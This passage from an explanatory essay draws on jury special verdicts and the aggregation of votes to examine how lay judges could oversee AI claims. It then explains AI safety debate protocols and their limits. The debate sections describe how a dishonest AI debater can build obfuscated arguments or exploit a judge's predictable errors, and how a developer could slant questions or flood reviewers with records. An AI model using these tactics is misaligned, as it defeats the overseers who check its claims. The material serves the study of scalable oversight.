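The government's stated reason is that trials lasting months impose personal and financial burdens on jurors. Belton, a lawyer, likewise thinks the main question is whether the change would reduce delays, rather than whether judges understand financial evidence better. Parliament heard that Lord Burnett, a former head of the judiciary, expected the time saved by having judges sit alone to be "enormous" (Hansard, 2026). But he was talking about relatively low-level cases, which the government has since decided to leave with juries.

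These are reasonable grounds for sparing jurors a very long trial, but they are not evidence that jurors would decide it wrongly. Likewise, if an AI overseer passes a long log to a specialist to save time, that does not show whether she could have judged it herself.

The English bill also had to cover cases that are only partly complex. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026), a record of April's committee debate, shows that a judge could sit alone if at least one charge was on a list of qualifying offences. Kieran Mullan, an opposition member, wanted to require every charge to be on the list. Under the original wording, a defendant accused of a listed fraud and an unlisted assault could lose the jury for both, although jurors regularly decide assault cases.

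### Whole cases and single questions

The Ross footnote belongs to a sentence about single issues, but the judges who relied on it removed juries from whole cases. The Ninth Circuit gave this mismatch as a reason for rejecting the exception. In the television case, jurors might have struggled to decide which Japanese and American models were similar enough for a price comparison. Whether the manufacturers had made a secret agreement and meant to destroy their competitors would have been more familiar questions. An exception for the whole case would have taken those questions from the jury too, although Becker thought that conspiracy and intent were the kinds of question juries traditionally decide well.

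A rule that sent whole AI claims to specialists would have the same fault. Suppose an AI agent has kept a company's accounts for a year, and its developer claims it did so properly. Judging how the agent valued the company's leases takes an accountant. But anyone can check whether it got the owner's approval before making large payments, or whether it told her about a loss when it found one. If the company sends the whole claim to accountants because the records are long, the owner loses her say on questions she can answer, some of which concern her own instructions.

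Whoever decides whether a claim is too complex may also have an interest in the answer. In the Boise Cascade case, the judge who found the jury incapable then took over its job. An AI developer could have a stronger motive, because calling a claim technical might spare it awkward questions from outsiders. A rule based on the volume of records would be especially easy to abuse, since an AI system can produce a million pages as easily as a hundred.

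The Third Circuit's safeguards would work here as well. Before taking a claim away from lay judges, an organisation could require someone independent of the developer to try dividing or simplifying the claim, and then to write down which question is still too hard for the judges and why.

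## Special verdict forms and the problem of combining answers

A court that doubts whether jurors can decide a whole case can keep the jury but ask it for a *special verdict*, a set of written answers to separate factual questions. A *general verdict*, by contrast, states only who wins. With a special verdict, the judge applies the law to the jury's answers to determine the winner. This leaves the facts to lay people and the law to a professional, but how the questions are written and how the answers are combined can each change the result.

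### Rule 49 and a form for a toxic injury

Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives American judges this option. The U.S. Court of International Trade's version, *Rule 49. Special Verdict; General Verdict and Questions*, sets out two ways of using written questions. Jurors only answer the questions under part (a), while under part (b) they also say who wins. Either way, the judge must give them the explanations they need.

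For the patient suing a drug company over her damaged liver, a short form under part (a) might read:

1. Has the plaintiff shown that the drug probably caused her liver damage? If not, stop here.
2. Has she shown that the company probably knew, or should have known, of this danger when it sold the drug? If not, stop here.
3. Has she shown that the company probably failed to give her doctor an adequate warning? If not, stop here.
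4. Has she shown that, with an adequate warning, her doctor probably would not have prescribed the drug? If not, stop here.
5. What sum would compensate her for the damage?
6. What percentage of the damage was due to her own carelessness?

Suppose the jurors answer yes to the first four questions, then put the damages at $400,000 and the plaintiff's share of the blame at 25%. In a state that reduces damages by that share, the judge enters judgment for $300,000. If they instead answer no to question 4, the company wins, even though the same jurors have found that its drug injured the plaintiff and that the company failed to warn her doctor.

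Under part (b), the jurors might answer no to question 4 and still write that the plaintiff wins. The judge can then follow the answers and enter judgment for the company, send the jurors back to reconsider, or order a new trial. If the answers also contradict each other, the judge must either send the jurors back or order a new trial.

The form may leave out a question, such as whether the patient sued in time. A party who wants the jury to decide that question has to ask before the jurors leave to deliberate. Otherwise the judge may decide it.

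Written answers are also useful when someone later finds a mistake. *Choosing the Right Verdict Form*, a guide for trial lawyers from the law firm WilmerHale, explains that an appeals court often has to order a new trial if a general verdict might rest on a faulty legal theory, because nobody knows which theory the jurors accepted. If the jurors made separate findings, the court may be able to apply the correct law to them. An overseer who keeps the separate answers about an AI claim can also check whether her conclusion still holds when one of them turns out to be wrong.

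### The jurors in Munafo

Charles Munafo maintained tracks for a Staten Island railway, which dismissed him in 1999 after disciplinary proceedings for alleged insubordination. He sued several managers, claiming they had punished him for safety complaints and union activity. In *Munafo v. Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (Korman, 2003), the jurors found that he had engaged in constitutionally protected speech. They then answered two questions about each manager.

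| Manager | Was the protected speech a substantial or motivating factor in the dismissal? | Would he have taken the same action without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorrentino | Yes | Yes |
| Argenziano | Yes | Yes |
| McCabe | Yes | Yes |
| Filimon | No | No |

A manager with both proper and improper motives is not liable if he would have done the same thing without the improper ones. The yes to the second question therefore cleared the first three men, and the no to the first question cleared Filimon. Judge Edward Korman entered judgment for all four.

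Moments later, some of the jurors told his law clerk that they were surprised and disappointed, because they had thought Munafo would win. Korman called them back. One juror complained that "you told us the law after we picked it", although Korman had explained the effect of that answer in his instructions before they deliberated. Korman concluded that the jurors had understood the question but misunderstood the consequence of their answer, and that this was no reason to change the judgment. In his view, a special verdict exists to stop jurors from choosing a winner first and then finding answers to match.

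Two jurors later signed statements saying they had misread the question and taken "yes" to mean that the manager dismissed Munafo because of his speech. Korman gave these statements little weight, partly because Munafo's lawyer had drafted them and the other five jurors had not signed anything similar. The appeals court upheld his decision in *Munafo v. Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (Wallace, 2004).

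The answers about Filimon suggest that the two jurors may have been right. If the speech played no substantial part in his decision, he would have made the same decision without it, so the second answer should have been yes. Wallace acknowledged the contradiction but found it harmless, because Munafo accepted that the jury had meant to clear Filimon. For all four men, the second answer is the same as the first, as it would be if the jurors had read both questions as asking whether the speech was to blame. But the answers about the other three managers also make sense taken literally. Two of these managers, for example, had heard Munafo's appeals against a decision he did not contest before them, and might have approved it whatever their motives.

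Courts limit what jurors can say about a verdict afterwards so that losing parties won't pester them into changing it. Someone overseeing an AI system has no such reason to avoid questioning lay judges again. If a lay judge gives two answers that cannot both be true, the overseer should reword the questions and ask again before relying on any of that judge's other answers.

It is harder to say whether lay judges should know the consequences of their answers. Korman describes another case in which jurors awarded a man $5,000 and found him 80% responsible for his own injuries. They hadn't realised that the court would reduce the award, and afterwards wanted to raise it to $25,000 so that he would receive the full $5,000. He received far less than they intended because they didn't know the rule, but if they had known it, they could have defeated it by adjusting the award.

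### How verdict forms affect jurors

Special verdicts ask jurors what happened and let the judge apply the rule, which makes sense given what jurors are good at. *Beyond “Guilty” or “Not Guilty”* (Nepveu, 2003) reports that studies often find jurors answer about 75% of questions about the facts of a case correctly, but recall the judge's instructions correctly only about half the time. Deliberation tends to correct mistakes about the facts and reinforce mistakes about the instructions.

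Jurors seem to like the forms. In the trials that Heuer and Penrod studied, jurors who used special verdict forms reported feeling better informed and more confident that they had understood the instructions. They found the forms most useful when there was a lot of information. But Heuer and Penrod did not assign the forms at random, so judges may have chosen them for particular kinds of trial. Jurors in the DNA experiment also praised the notes and notebooks, though these did little for their scores.

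In studies, step-by-step questions have helped people learn a rule more than use it. Nepveu describes a mock civil trial in which jurors with special verdict forms understood the burden of proof better than other jurors but were no better at applying it. Comiskey (2016), in *Tempest in a Teapot*, reviews research on decision trees, which lead jurors through a legal rule in yes-or-no steps. In one Australian experiment, people who received a chart as well as spoken instructions defined self-defence 11% better than people who only heard the instructions, but the chart made no significant difference when they applied the definition to new situations. In a study of 665 people, a decision tree alone raised scores by 6%, which could have been chance, while simplifying the instructions' language raised them by 15%.

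Jurors also have to use the aid. A Canadian experiment with 545 people found no benefit from a decision tree, and recordings showed that the juries had not used it while deliberating, much like the juries that ignored or abandoned the DNA checklist. By contrast, Sood (2023) recounts in *Reaching a Verdict* how jurors in the fraud trial of the entrepreneur Elizabeth Holmes used an aid of their own. They had sat through 18 weeks in court and received nearly 40 pages of instructions, but the verdict form gave them no guidance. One juror made a worksheet listing what each charge required, and the others worked from copies.

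*Diverging Decisions?* (2025) tested whether the verdict form affects the outcome. In its fictional case, a man suspected his maid of stealing jewellery that later turned up in his home. He told the alleged theft to a country club where she had applied for work, and she sued him for defamation. In the first experiment, 267 people read a summary and decided alone. Some gave a general verdict, and others also wrote down their reasons, either before or after deciding. The rest answered four questions without saying who should win.

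| Question | Answers that favoured the maid |
|---|---|
| Did she prove that he made a defamatory statement about her? | 68% |
| Did she prove that it injured her? | 68% |
| Did she prove malice or reckless disregard for her interests? | 49% |
| Did he prove that the statement was true? | 83% (no) |

To win, the maid needed favorable answers to all four questions, and people who used this form were much less likely to find for her than people in any other group. Only 35 of the 71 people who used it found malice or recklessness, so at most 35 could have found for her. Across all groups, 176 of the 267 participants found for her, so at least 141 of the 196 who didn't use this form, or 72%, must have done so. Requiring reasons had no clear effect on how people decided.

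In the second experiment, 220 people in 49 juries listened to a longer version of the case and deliberated over Zoom. The maid won in two of the 27 juries that answered the questions and gave reasons for each answer. She won in five of the 22 juries asked for a general verdict, and eight of the 22 could not agree. The comparison is uneven because only the general-verdict juries had to be unanimous. Among the juries that reached a verdict, she won 5 of 14 general verdicts and 2 of 27 special verdicts, a difference that is probably not due to chance.

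Seventeen of the 27 juries answered no to the first question, which was enough to defeat her claim. That question used the legal term "defamatory", so some juries may have made a mistake about the law, which the form should have kept out of their task. Asking whether he told the club that she had stolen the jewellery would have been closer to a pure question of fact.

The researchers suspect that many participants did not realise what effect their answers would have, although the form told them which combination led to damages. Another explanation is that people who give a general verdict overlook a weak element, and separate questions make them consider it. The case was fairly balanced and had no correct verdict, so the experiments cannot show which form is more accurate. In the second experiment, jurors who answered the questions were more confident in the result, but that is not evidence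 that they were right.

Some countries require written reasons as well. In Spain, jurors explain why they found each fact proved or not proved, and the judge checks that the explanation is adequate. Burd and Hans (2018), in *Reasoned Verdicts*, mention a Spanish jury that gave "witnesses" as its reason for an acquittal. They doubt that the requirement improves decisions much, because people often decide first and find reasons afterwards. The reasons may still help someone else find a mistake.

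### Mercy and the choice of questions

Special verdicts are common in American civil trials but rare in criminal ones, mainly because courts want to leave juries room for mercy. The leading case is United States v. Spock (1969), about five men accused of conspiring to help others resist the Vietnam draft. The jury, which had to answer ten questions from the trial judge along with giving a general verdict, convicted four of the men. An appeals court overturned the convictions, writing that a jury "must be permitted to look at more than logic". It feared that a reluctant juror, led from one logical answer to the next, might convict someone she would have acquitted if she had considered the case as a whole.

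In *What's So Special About General Verdicts?*, Avani Sood replies that a general verdict can also hurt a defendant, because nobody can see whether the jurors skipped an element of the crime or convicted him out of prejudice. She later surveyed more than 1,600 judges, lawyers and members of the public. Most groups, including criminal defence lawyers, favoured having jurors answer questions about each element before they reached their own verdict. Prosecutors and judges preferred general verdicts, but even they did not expect the questions to disadvantage defendants.

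*Diverging Decisions?* summarises two experiments in which Sood tested these predictions with mock criminal cases. In the first, step-by-step questions did not improve participants' understanding of the law, but they led to more acquittals, the opposite of what the Spock court feared. In the second, about a mercy killing, the questions seemed to make participants more lenient towards Christian defendants but not towards a Muslim one.

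A court can ask jurors a question that lets them show mercy and then disregard their answer. Comiskey describes a dentist convicted of bribing police union officials to renew a contract. The jurors found that he owned shares in his company and had influence over it, but answered no when asked whether he should forfeit the shares. The judge overrode that answer because the law made forfeiture mandatory.

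Mercy matters less when a lay judge is deciding whether an AI system's claim is true, but she may notice a problem that none of the questions covers. For example, she might see that every test in a log passed but that they all finished in the same second. A form with only yes-or-no questions gives her nowhere to report this. An extra open question, such as "What, if anything, makes you doubt the claim?", would let her report it.

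The other long-standing objection is that whoever writes the questions gains power over the result. When the Supreme Court approved amendments to the rules in 1963, Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas objected that Rule 49 weakened juries and let judges decide more cases "according to their own judgments". WilmerHale advises lawyers to consider a general verdict if their client is sympathetic, and says separate questions will often serve them better if the client is unsympathetic or the legal argument is technical.

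Judge Jerome Frank thought general verdicts were worse than special verdicts. He compared them to the oracle at Delphi because nobody could tell how the jury had reached them, and he believed they left as much room as possible for appeals to prejudice. Written questions at least leave a record that critics can examine, including what the drafter chose to ask.

Letting both sides help write the form gives some protection against slanted questions, but less against confusing ones, since both sides had approved the questions in Munafo. Longer forms also lead to mistakes. WilmerHale describes an Arkansas trial in which exhausted jurors faced more than 20 verdict forms and entered a $350,000 award under the wrong heading, so the court threw it out. An AI developer that writes the questions for the people who judge its claims could avoid scrutiny of the weakest part of a claim by not asking about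 it. Someone independent should be able to add questions, as a party to a lawsuit can under Rule 49.

### When the answers don't add up

Even clear, fair questions can produce a strange result when several people answer them. Suppose three jurors decide the drug case by majority vote, and the plaintiff has to prove both that the drug caused the damage and that the company gave no adequate warning.

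| | Did the drug cause the damage? | Was the warning inadequate? | Should the plaintiff win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror B | Yes | No | No |
| Juror C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each element is decided in the plaintiff's favor by two votes to one, so a judge who combines the majority answers will find for the plaintiff. If the jurors vote on the whole claim instead, she loses, because two of the three reject it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox. Each juror is consistent, but the two who reject the claim do so for different reasons, and neither reason has majority support.

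The result can occur if a court accepts ten votes out of twelve. Two jurors might reject the first element and two others the second, so each element has ten votes but only eight jurors accept the whole claim. The result cannot occur if the jurors must be unanimous on every answer, because each juror must then accept every element.

### Voting by element and voting on the whole

To compare how often each method reaches the right answer, suppose that each of the three jurors has a 70% chance of being right about each element, and that their errors are independent across both jurors and elements. The plaintiff should win only if both elements are true.

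If each juror has a probability *p* of giving a certain answer, the chance that at least two of the three give it is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three judges each decide an element independently and are right with probability *p* = 0.7, the majority is right about that element with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are.

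When both elements of a claim are true, a vote by element accepts the claim if a majority gets each element right, which happens with probability 0.784 × 0.784 ≈ 0.61. In a vote on the whole, a juror accepts the claim only if she gets both elements right herself, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With *p* = 0.49, the formula gives a majority for the claim about 49% of the time.

Now suppose one element is false. Jurors voting by element wrongly accept the claim if the majority is right about the true element and wrong about the false one, which has probability 0.784 × 0.216 ≈ 0.17. A single juror makes both judgments with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so by the formula, a majority voting on the whole claim wrongly accepts it with probability of about 0.11.

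The same method works for larger panels.

| Panel and method | Accepts a claim when both elements are true | Accepts a claim when one element is false |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people, by element | 61% | 17% |
| 3 people, on the whole | 49% | 11% |
| 11 people, by element | 85% | 7% |
| 11 people, on the whole | 47% | 1% |

Voting by element makes better use of what people get right. A juror who is right about the drug and wrong about the warning still contributes a correct vote on the drug. If she votes only on the whole claim, her one mistake makes her vote no. Both true and false claims are therefore harder to win when jurors vote this way.

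Adding people makes a vote by element more likely to accept true claims and reject false ones. It makes a vote on the whole even less likely to accept a false claim, but also slightly less likely to accept a true one, because each person accepts a true claim only 49% of the time and a larger panel is more likely to reflect that narrow majority against it. With a very large panel of independent people, voting by element would almost always be right, while voting on the whole would reject nearly every true claim. But adding people won't correct a mistake that many of them share.

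For a panel of three, the choice depends on how harmful wrong acceptances are compared with wrong rejections. Voting by element accepts about 13 more of every 100 true claims and about 6 more of every 100 claims with one false element. If the two kinds of claim are equally common, voting by element is better unless a wrong acceptance does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

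An overseer of an AI system should usually worry more about wrongly accepting a claim than about wrongly rejecting one. If she wrongly rejects the claim that a software update is safe for a hospital to install, the hospital waits and the developer has a reason to come back with better evidence. If she wrongly accepts it, the hospital installs the update and may not discover the mistake until something fails. A system in training would also be rewarded for the false claim. But waiting could be more dangerous if attackers are already using the security hole that the update closes.

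A small panel that wants to avoid accepting false claims can vote on the claim as a whole, or it can require more votes for each element. Spain uses different thresholds for different errors. Burd and Hans report that seven of nine jurors must agree on a fact that counts against the accused, but only five on a fact in the accused's favour. But a strict threshold can also lead a panel to reject most true claims. If all three people in the example had to agree on both elements, they would accept fewer than 1% of the claims with one false element, but only 12% of the true ones.

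The overseer can also record each person's answers and count the votes both by element and on the whole claim. If a majority accepts the whole claim, a majority must also accept each element, so the two counts can disagree only when every element gets a majority but the whole claim does not. In the example this happens with about 13% of true claims and 6% of claims with one false element. She could then ask the panel to discuss the elements on which its members differ, instead of letting the counting rule decide.

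### The conjunction problem

Combining answers can go wrong even with a single juror who makes no mistakes, a difficulty known as the *conjunction problem*. In a civil case the plaintiff normally has to show that each element is more likely true than not (a probability above 0.5). Suppose a careful juror thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the drug caused the damage and a 0.6 chance that the warning was inadequate. Both elements meet the standard, so the plaintiff wins. But if the elements are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the juror should think the plaintiff probably has no valid claim.

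The probability of the whole claim falls further as elements are added. Three independent elements, each with a probability of 0.6, give a combined probability of about 0.22. For the whole claim to be more likely than not, two equally probable independent elements would each need a probability above about 0.71, and five would each need one above about 0.87.

The elements of a real case often depend on each other, which makes the problem smaller. In the drug case, for example, evidence that the company hid a worrying study supports both elements. The chance that both are true is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *if the first is true*. Suppose a juror puts the chance that the drug caused the damage at 0.6, and would put the chance of an inadequate warning at 0.9 if she were sure of the first element. The chance of both is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the plaintiff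 should win after all.

A court could tell jurors to multiply the probabilities of the elements, but a plaintiff with many elements to prove would then need near certainty on each. Many people would also find it odd for a plaintiff to lose after proving everything the law requires. But testing each element separately makes the result depend on how finely the claim is divided. A claim with a 0.36 chance of being true fails as one question but passes as two questions at 0.6 each.

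On this arithmetic, special verdicts should help plaintiffs, and some legal scholars have argued that they do. But WilmerHale reports that trial lawyers generally believe special verdicts usually help defendants, and the maid in the defamation experiments did worse with them. A likely reason is that jurors who give a general verdict don't multiply probabilities either. Research summarised in *Diverging Decisions?* suggests that they build a story from the evidence and choose the verdict that fits it best. If the story is convincing, jurors can overlook weak support for one element, such as the employer's malice, unless they are asked about it separately.

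The same arithmetic applies when someone splits up an AI claim, whether with a form or through a debate between two systems. If a claim depends on ten independent steps and each has a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 0.35. A lay judge could reasonably approve every step, and the claim would still probably be false. In a debate, errors shared among the pieces add a further difficulty.

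### What a yes or no leaves out

Part of the problem is that a verdict form reduces a degree of belief to yes or no. A juror who thinks an element is 51% likely and one who is almost certain of it both write "yes", and the person who combines the answers cannot tell them apart. Two elements at 0.95 give about a 0.90 chance that both are true, while two at 0.55 give about 0.30, yet both pairs appear on the form as "yes, yes". A claim can even pass while a more probable one fails. A claim with elements at 0.99 and 0.45 fails, although its probability of about 0.45 is higher than the 0.30 of the claim that passes with two elements at 0.55.

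The same thing happens when we combine different people's answers. If three lay judges put the chance that an update is safe at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the majority says it is safe, even though their average is 0.38. The third judge may have noticed something that the other two missed.

An overseer can wait until the last step to convert probabilities into a decision. She could ask each lay judge how likely the update is to close the security hole and, if it does, how likely it is to leave the patient monitors working. Multiplying the two answers gives that judge's probability for the whole claim. This works even if the two elements are related, because the second question assumes that the hole is closed.

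People who misuse a DNA statistic may also estimate probabilities poorly, so figures such as 0.55 could look more precise than they are. The overseer can test her judges on questions with known answers and check how often they are right when they say they are 90% sure. If their numbers are unreliable, a rougher scale such as "doubtful", "probable" and "almost certain" would still separate a claim with two firm answers from one with two hesitant ones.

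## Breaking an AI claim into pieces a lay judge can check

*Decomposition* means splitting a claim into smaller questions whose answers together settle it. A jury with a verdict form has to answer nearly every question on it, which is manageable when there are six, but a claim about a large computer program may depend on thousands. AI researchers have designed debates in which two systems split the claim and a person answers only one of the questions.

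### How recursive debate works

In a *recursive debate*, one AI system, Alice, defends a claim, and another, Bob, attacks it:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims that would together prove it.
2. Bob chooses one subclaim that he says is false.
3. Alice splits that subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob chooses again.
4. When the disputed piece is small enough, a human judge decides whether it is true. If it is, Alice wins the whole debate. If it is false, Bob wins.

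If Alice splits each piece into ten and the debate lasts five rounds, her full argument has 100,000 smallest pieces, and the judge checks one. The judge doesn't need to check the others because Bob wanted to win, so he would have chosen a false piece if he could find one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system, acting as reviewer, says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can settle this by looking up which version is installed, without having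 read the program. But she depends on the reviewer, because she will approve any bug it misses.

### What perfect play could achieve

OpenAI's 2018 paper on debate includes a theorem about what a limited judge could settle this way. The judge is a computer program that can take only a *polynomial* number of steps, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These are thought to include many that the judge could not solve alone, such as finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

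The judge can check a count of prime numbers, for example, by doing only simple addition and testing one number. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and these two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, and Alice splits it again. After about 20 splits, she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 999,981, is prime. The judge sees that it is divisible by 3, and Alice loses.

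But Bob had to know which half was wrong every time. That is easy for primes below a million, but for primes below a 100-digit number, the fastest method the paper cites would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps. "Perfect play" therefore means that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a flaw. The OpenAI researchers hoped that nearly perfect debaters would be nearly as honest as perfect ones, but conceded that this was "far from a solid argument".

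*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) removes the need for unlimited computing power by designing debates that an honest system can win in a polynomial number of steps, but the system has to write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Recursive debate is attractive because the debaters write out only the disputed part.

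### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's work by *debate query complexity*. This is the fewest bits (zeros or ones) of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, whatever the dishonest side does. Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) }

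Here *f* is a yes-or-no problem, DQC(*f*) is its debate query complexity, and *n* is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly is a slightly larger version of PSPACE in which the computer also gets a fixed set of hints for each length of question. O(log *n*) means at most some constant times the logarithm of *n*. According to the theorem, the problems in PSPACE/poly are exactly those a judge can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits, so doubling the question's length adds only a constant number of bits.

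The proof uses a method called *cross-examination*. Alice writes down every step of the calculation that the judge would otherwise have to do, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then checks that step's result against its two inputs. If the calculation has *m* steps, the pointer takes log₂ *m* bits and the check takes three more, so the judge reads about 23 bits for a million steps and about 43 for a trillion. No method could do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge must inspect at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a question a million bits long.

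This theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many questions the judge would have to answer if some were about human values and so couldn't be answered by a written-out calculation.

### Few questions can still be hard ones

Debate query complexity measures how much the judge reads, but not how much she needs to know to understand it. In the proof, her last question is whether a simple logical operation has the right result, which she could look up in a table with four rows. In a debate about giving frail patients a new blood thinner, the last question might be whether the trial's doctors should have counted a certain kind of bleed as major. That is also a single yes-or-no question, but she would need a clinician's knowledge to answer it.

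A lay judge can sometimes check a step without understanding its terms. OpenAI's paper describes a hypothetical dispute about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the debate narrows to an inference about "functors", a concept from advanced algebra. Both sides accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique, but a judge who has never heard of a functor can see that it follows. Alice cannot then claim that the mistake was in an earlier step, because she said this was the first one.

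The paper predicts that readers will feel uneasy about this, and they have good reason to. If "unique" meant slightly different things in two of the statements, the inference could fail without the judge noticing. Experiments with human judges would have to measure how often people get such steps right.

Other questions stay hard however finely a debater divides them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. Experts may disagree about the answer, and a mistake could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Breaking a claim into pieces is still worthwhile if people judge the pieces better than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often they do.

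*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 account of debates between people, explains why expert knowledge can be hard to break into pieces. An experienced physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer because she has seen many similar problems. To convince a layperson, she would have to replace that experience with explicit steps, and the resulting argument may be enormous or may not match how she reached the answer. She might then be unable to find a mistake in it herself.

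### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem in the same debates. A dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X apart from itself. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but he has to guess which, because being able to tell for every X would let him find the factors. After many splits, he will almost certainly have chosen a range that contains no factor. The judge will then answer the last question correctly but wrongly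 declare Alice the winner.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a real judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and therefore expect Bob to fail. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, and they saw no clear way to tell these from honest arguments. To construct one, the dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He assumes it is true, then picks another. If his answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims of this kind are all true is about one in a thousand. So he has almost certainly assumed something false, but neither he nor his opponent knows what.

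The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up for these debates had about 30 pieces each when less than half complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final piece to side with the honest debater. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw or would take many flaws to overturn.

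### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues presents a protocol for arguments that a few flaws cannot overturn. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice (the prover) still splits the claim, but Bob (the estimator) now gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error.

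Suppose Alice has split a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true and still maintain that the whole claim is false. If Alice disputes one of his estimates, that subclaim will probably be true, so his estimate will be off by only one percentage point. She gains almost nothing by disputing it, so hiding the flaw from everyone no longer helps her.

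But Bob could give the same answers about a true claim with 100 necessary parts, and if Alice cannot show that his numbers are badly wrong, she will lose that debate too. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* split of her claim, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the overall result is wrong with probability at most ρ × δ, where ρ is fixed in advance. When ρ is small, small errors in the subclaims cannot greatly change the result. If no stable split exists, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, since an honest Bob can still defeat false claims.

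Training real models this way may be harder than the theory suggests. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long stories, and the models did not learn to reason truthfully. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn from training, and deny that model size is the whole explanation. But each model had only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well much larger models would do.

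### How much a few mistakes can matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of claim. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that a few mistakes would overturn her conclusion, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that one.

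For example, Alice might claim that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a method, and say that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it. Checking one of the 66 at random then has about a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim, and checking ten different ones would find at least one about 96% of the time. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the method, a single mistake could reverse the result, and one random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can object to such a narrow majority, and Alice then loses even if she counted correctly.

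Li and colleagues calculate ρ for any rule that combines subclaims. If the rule is a majority vote and two-thirds of the subclaims support the result, ρ is 4, whether there are 99 subclaims or 9,999. If all *n* subclaims must be true, ρ is *n*. When Alice's answer is false and the debate goes *d* levels deep, one run has a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ of catching her. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching her. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, of the smallest pieces.

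Li and colleagues prove that if the only way to use human judgment is to ask people questions, any method of finding the flaw needs on the order of ρᵈ of them, so no protocol can do substantially better in general. Their guarantee also covers each individual claim, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many claims.

Many safety claims are true only if every part is true. The claim that an update leaves all of a hospital's 500 patient monitors working is false if one monitor fails, so ρ is 500. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar limit with a different method. They doubt that the two systems in a debate will be equally able or that one of them will be truthful, so they have a single AI system prove its answer to the judge. Spot checks are enough if a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result, but the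 judge may have to check every answer if the result depends on all of them.

Chen and colleagues suggest making claims less fragile by rewording a question or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. This does not help with systematic errors.

### When the judge gives the wrong answer

A debate is no more reliable than the judge's answer to its last question. Suppose a claim has ten required pieces and a lay judge has a 95% chance of being right about each. If her mistakes are independent, her chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are related, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. To have a 95% chance of getting all ten right with independent mistakes, she would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each.

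If the judge checks only one of the ten pieces, and a dishonest Bob attacking a true claim can predict which pieces she will get wrong, he will choose one of those for her to check. At least one such piece exists about 40% of the time, so he wins as often as he would if she checked all ten.

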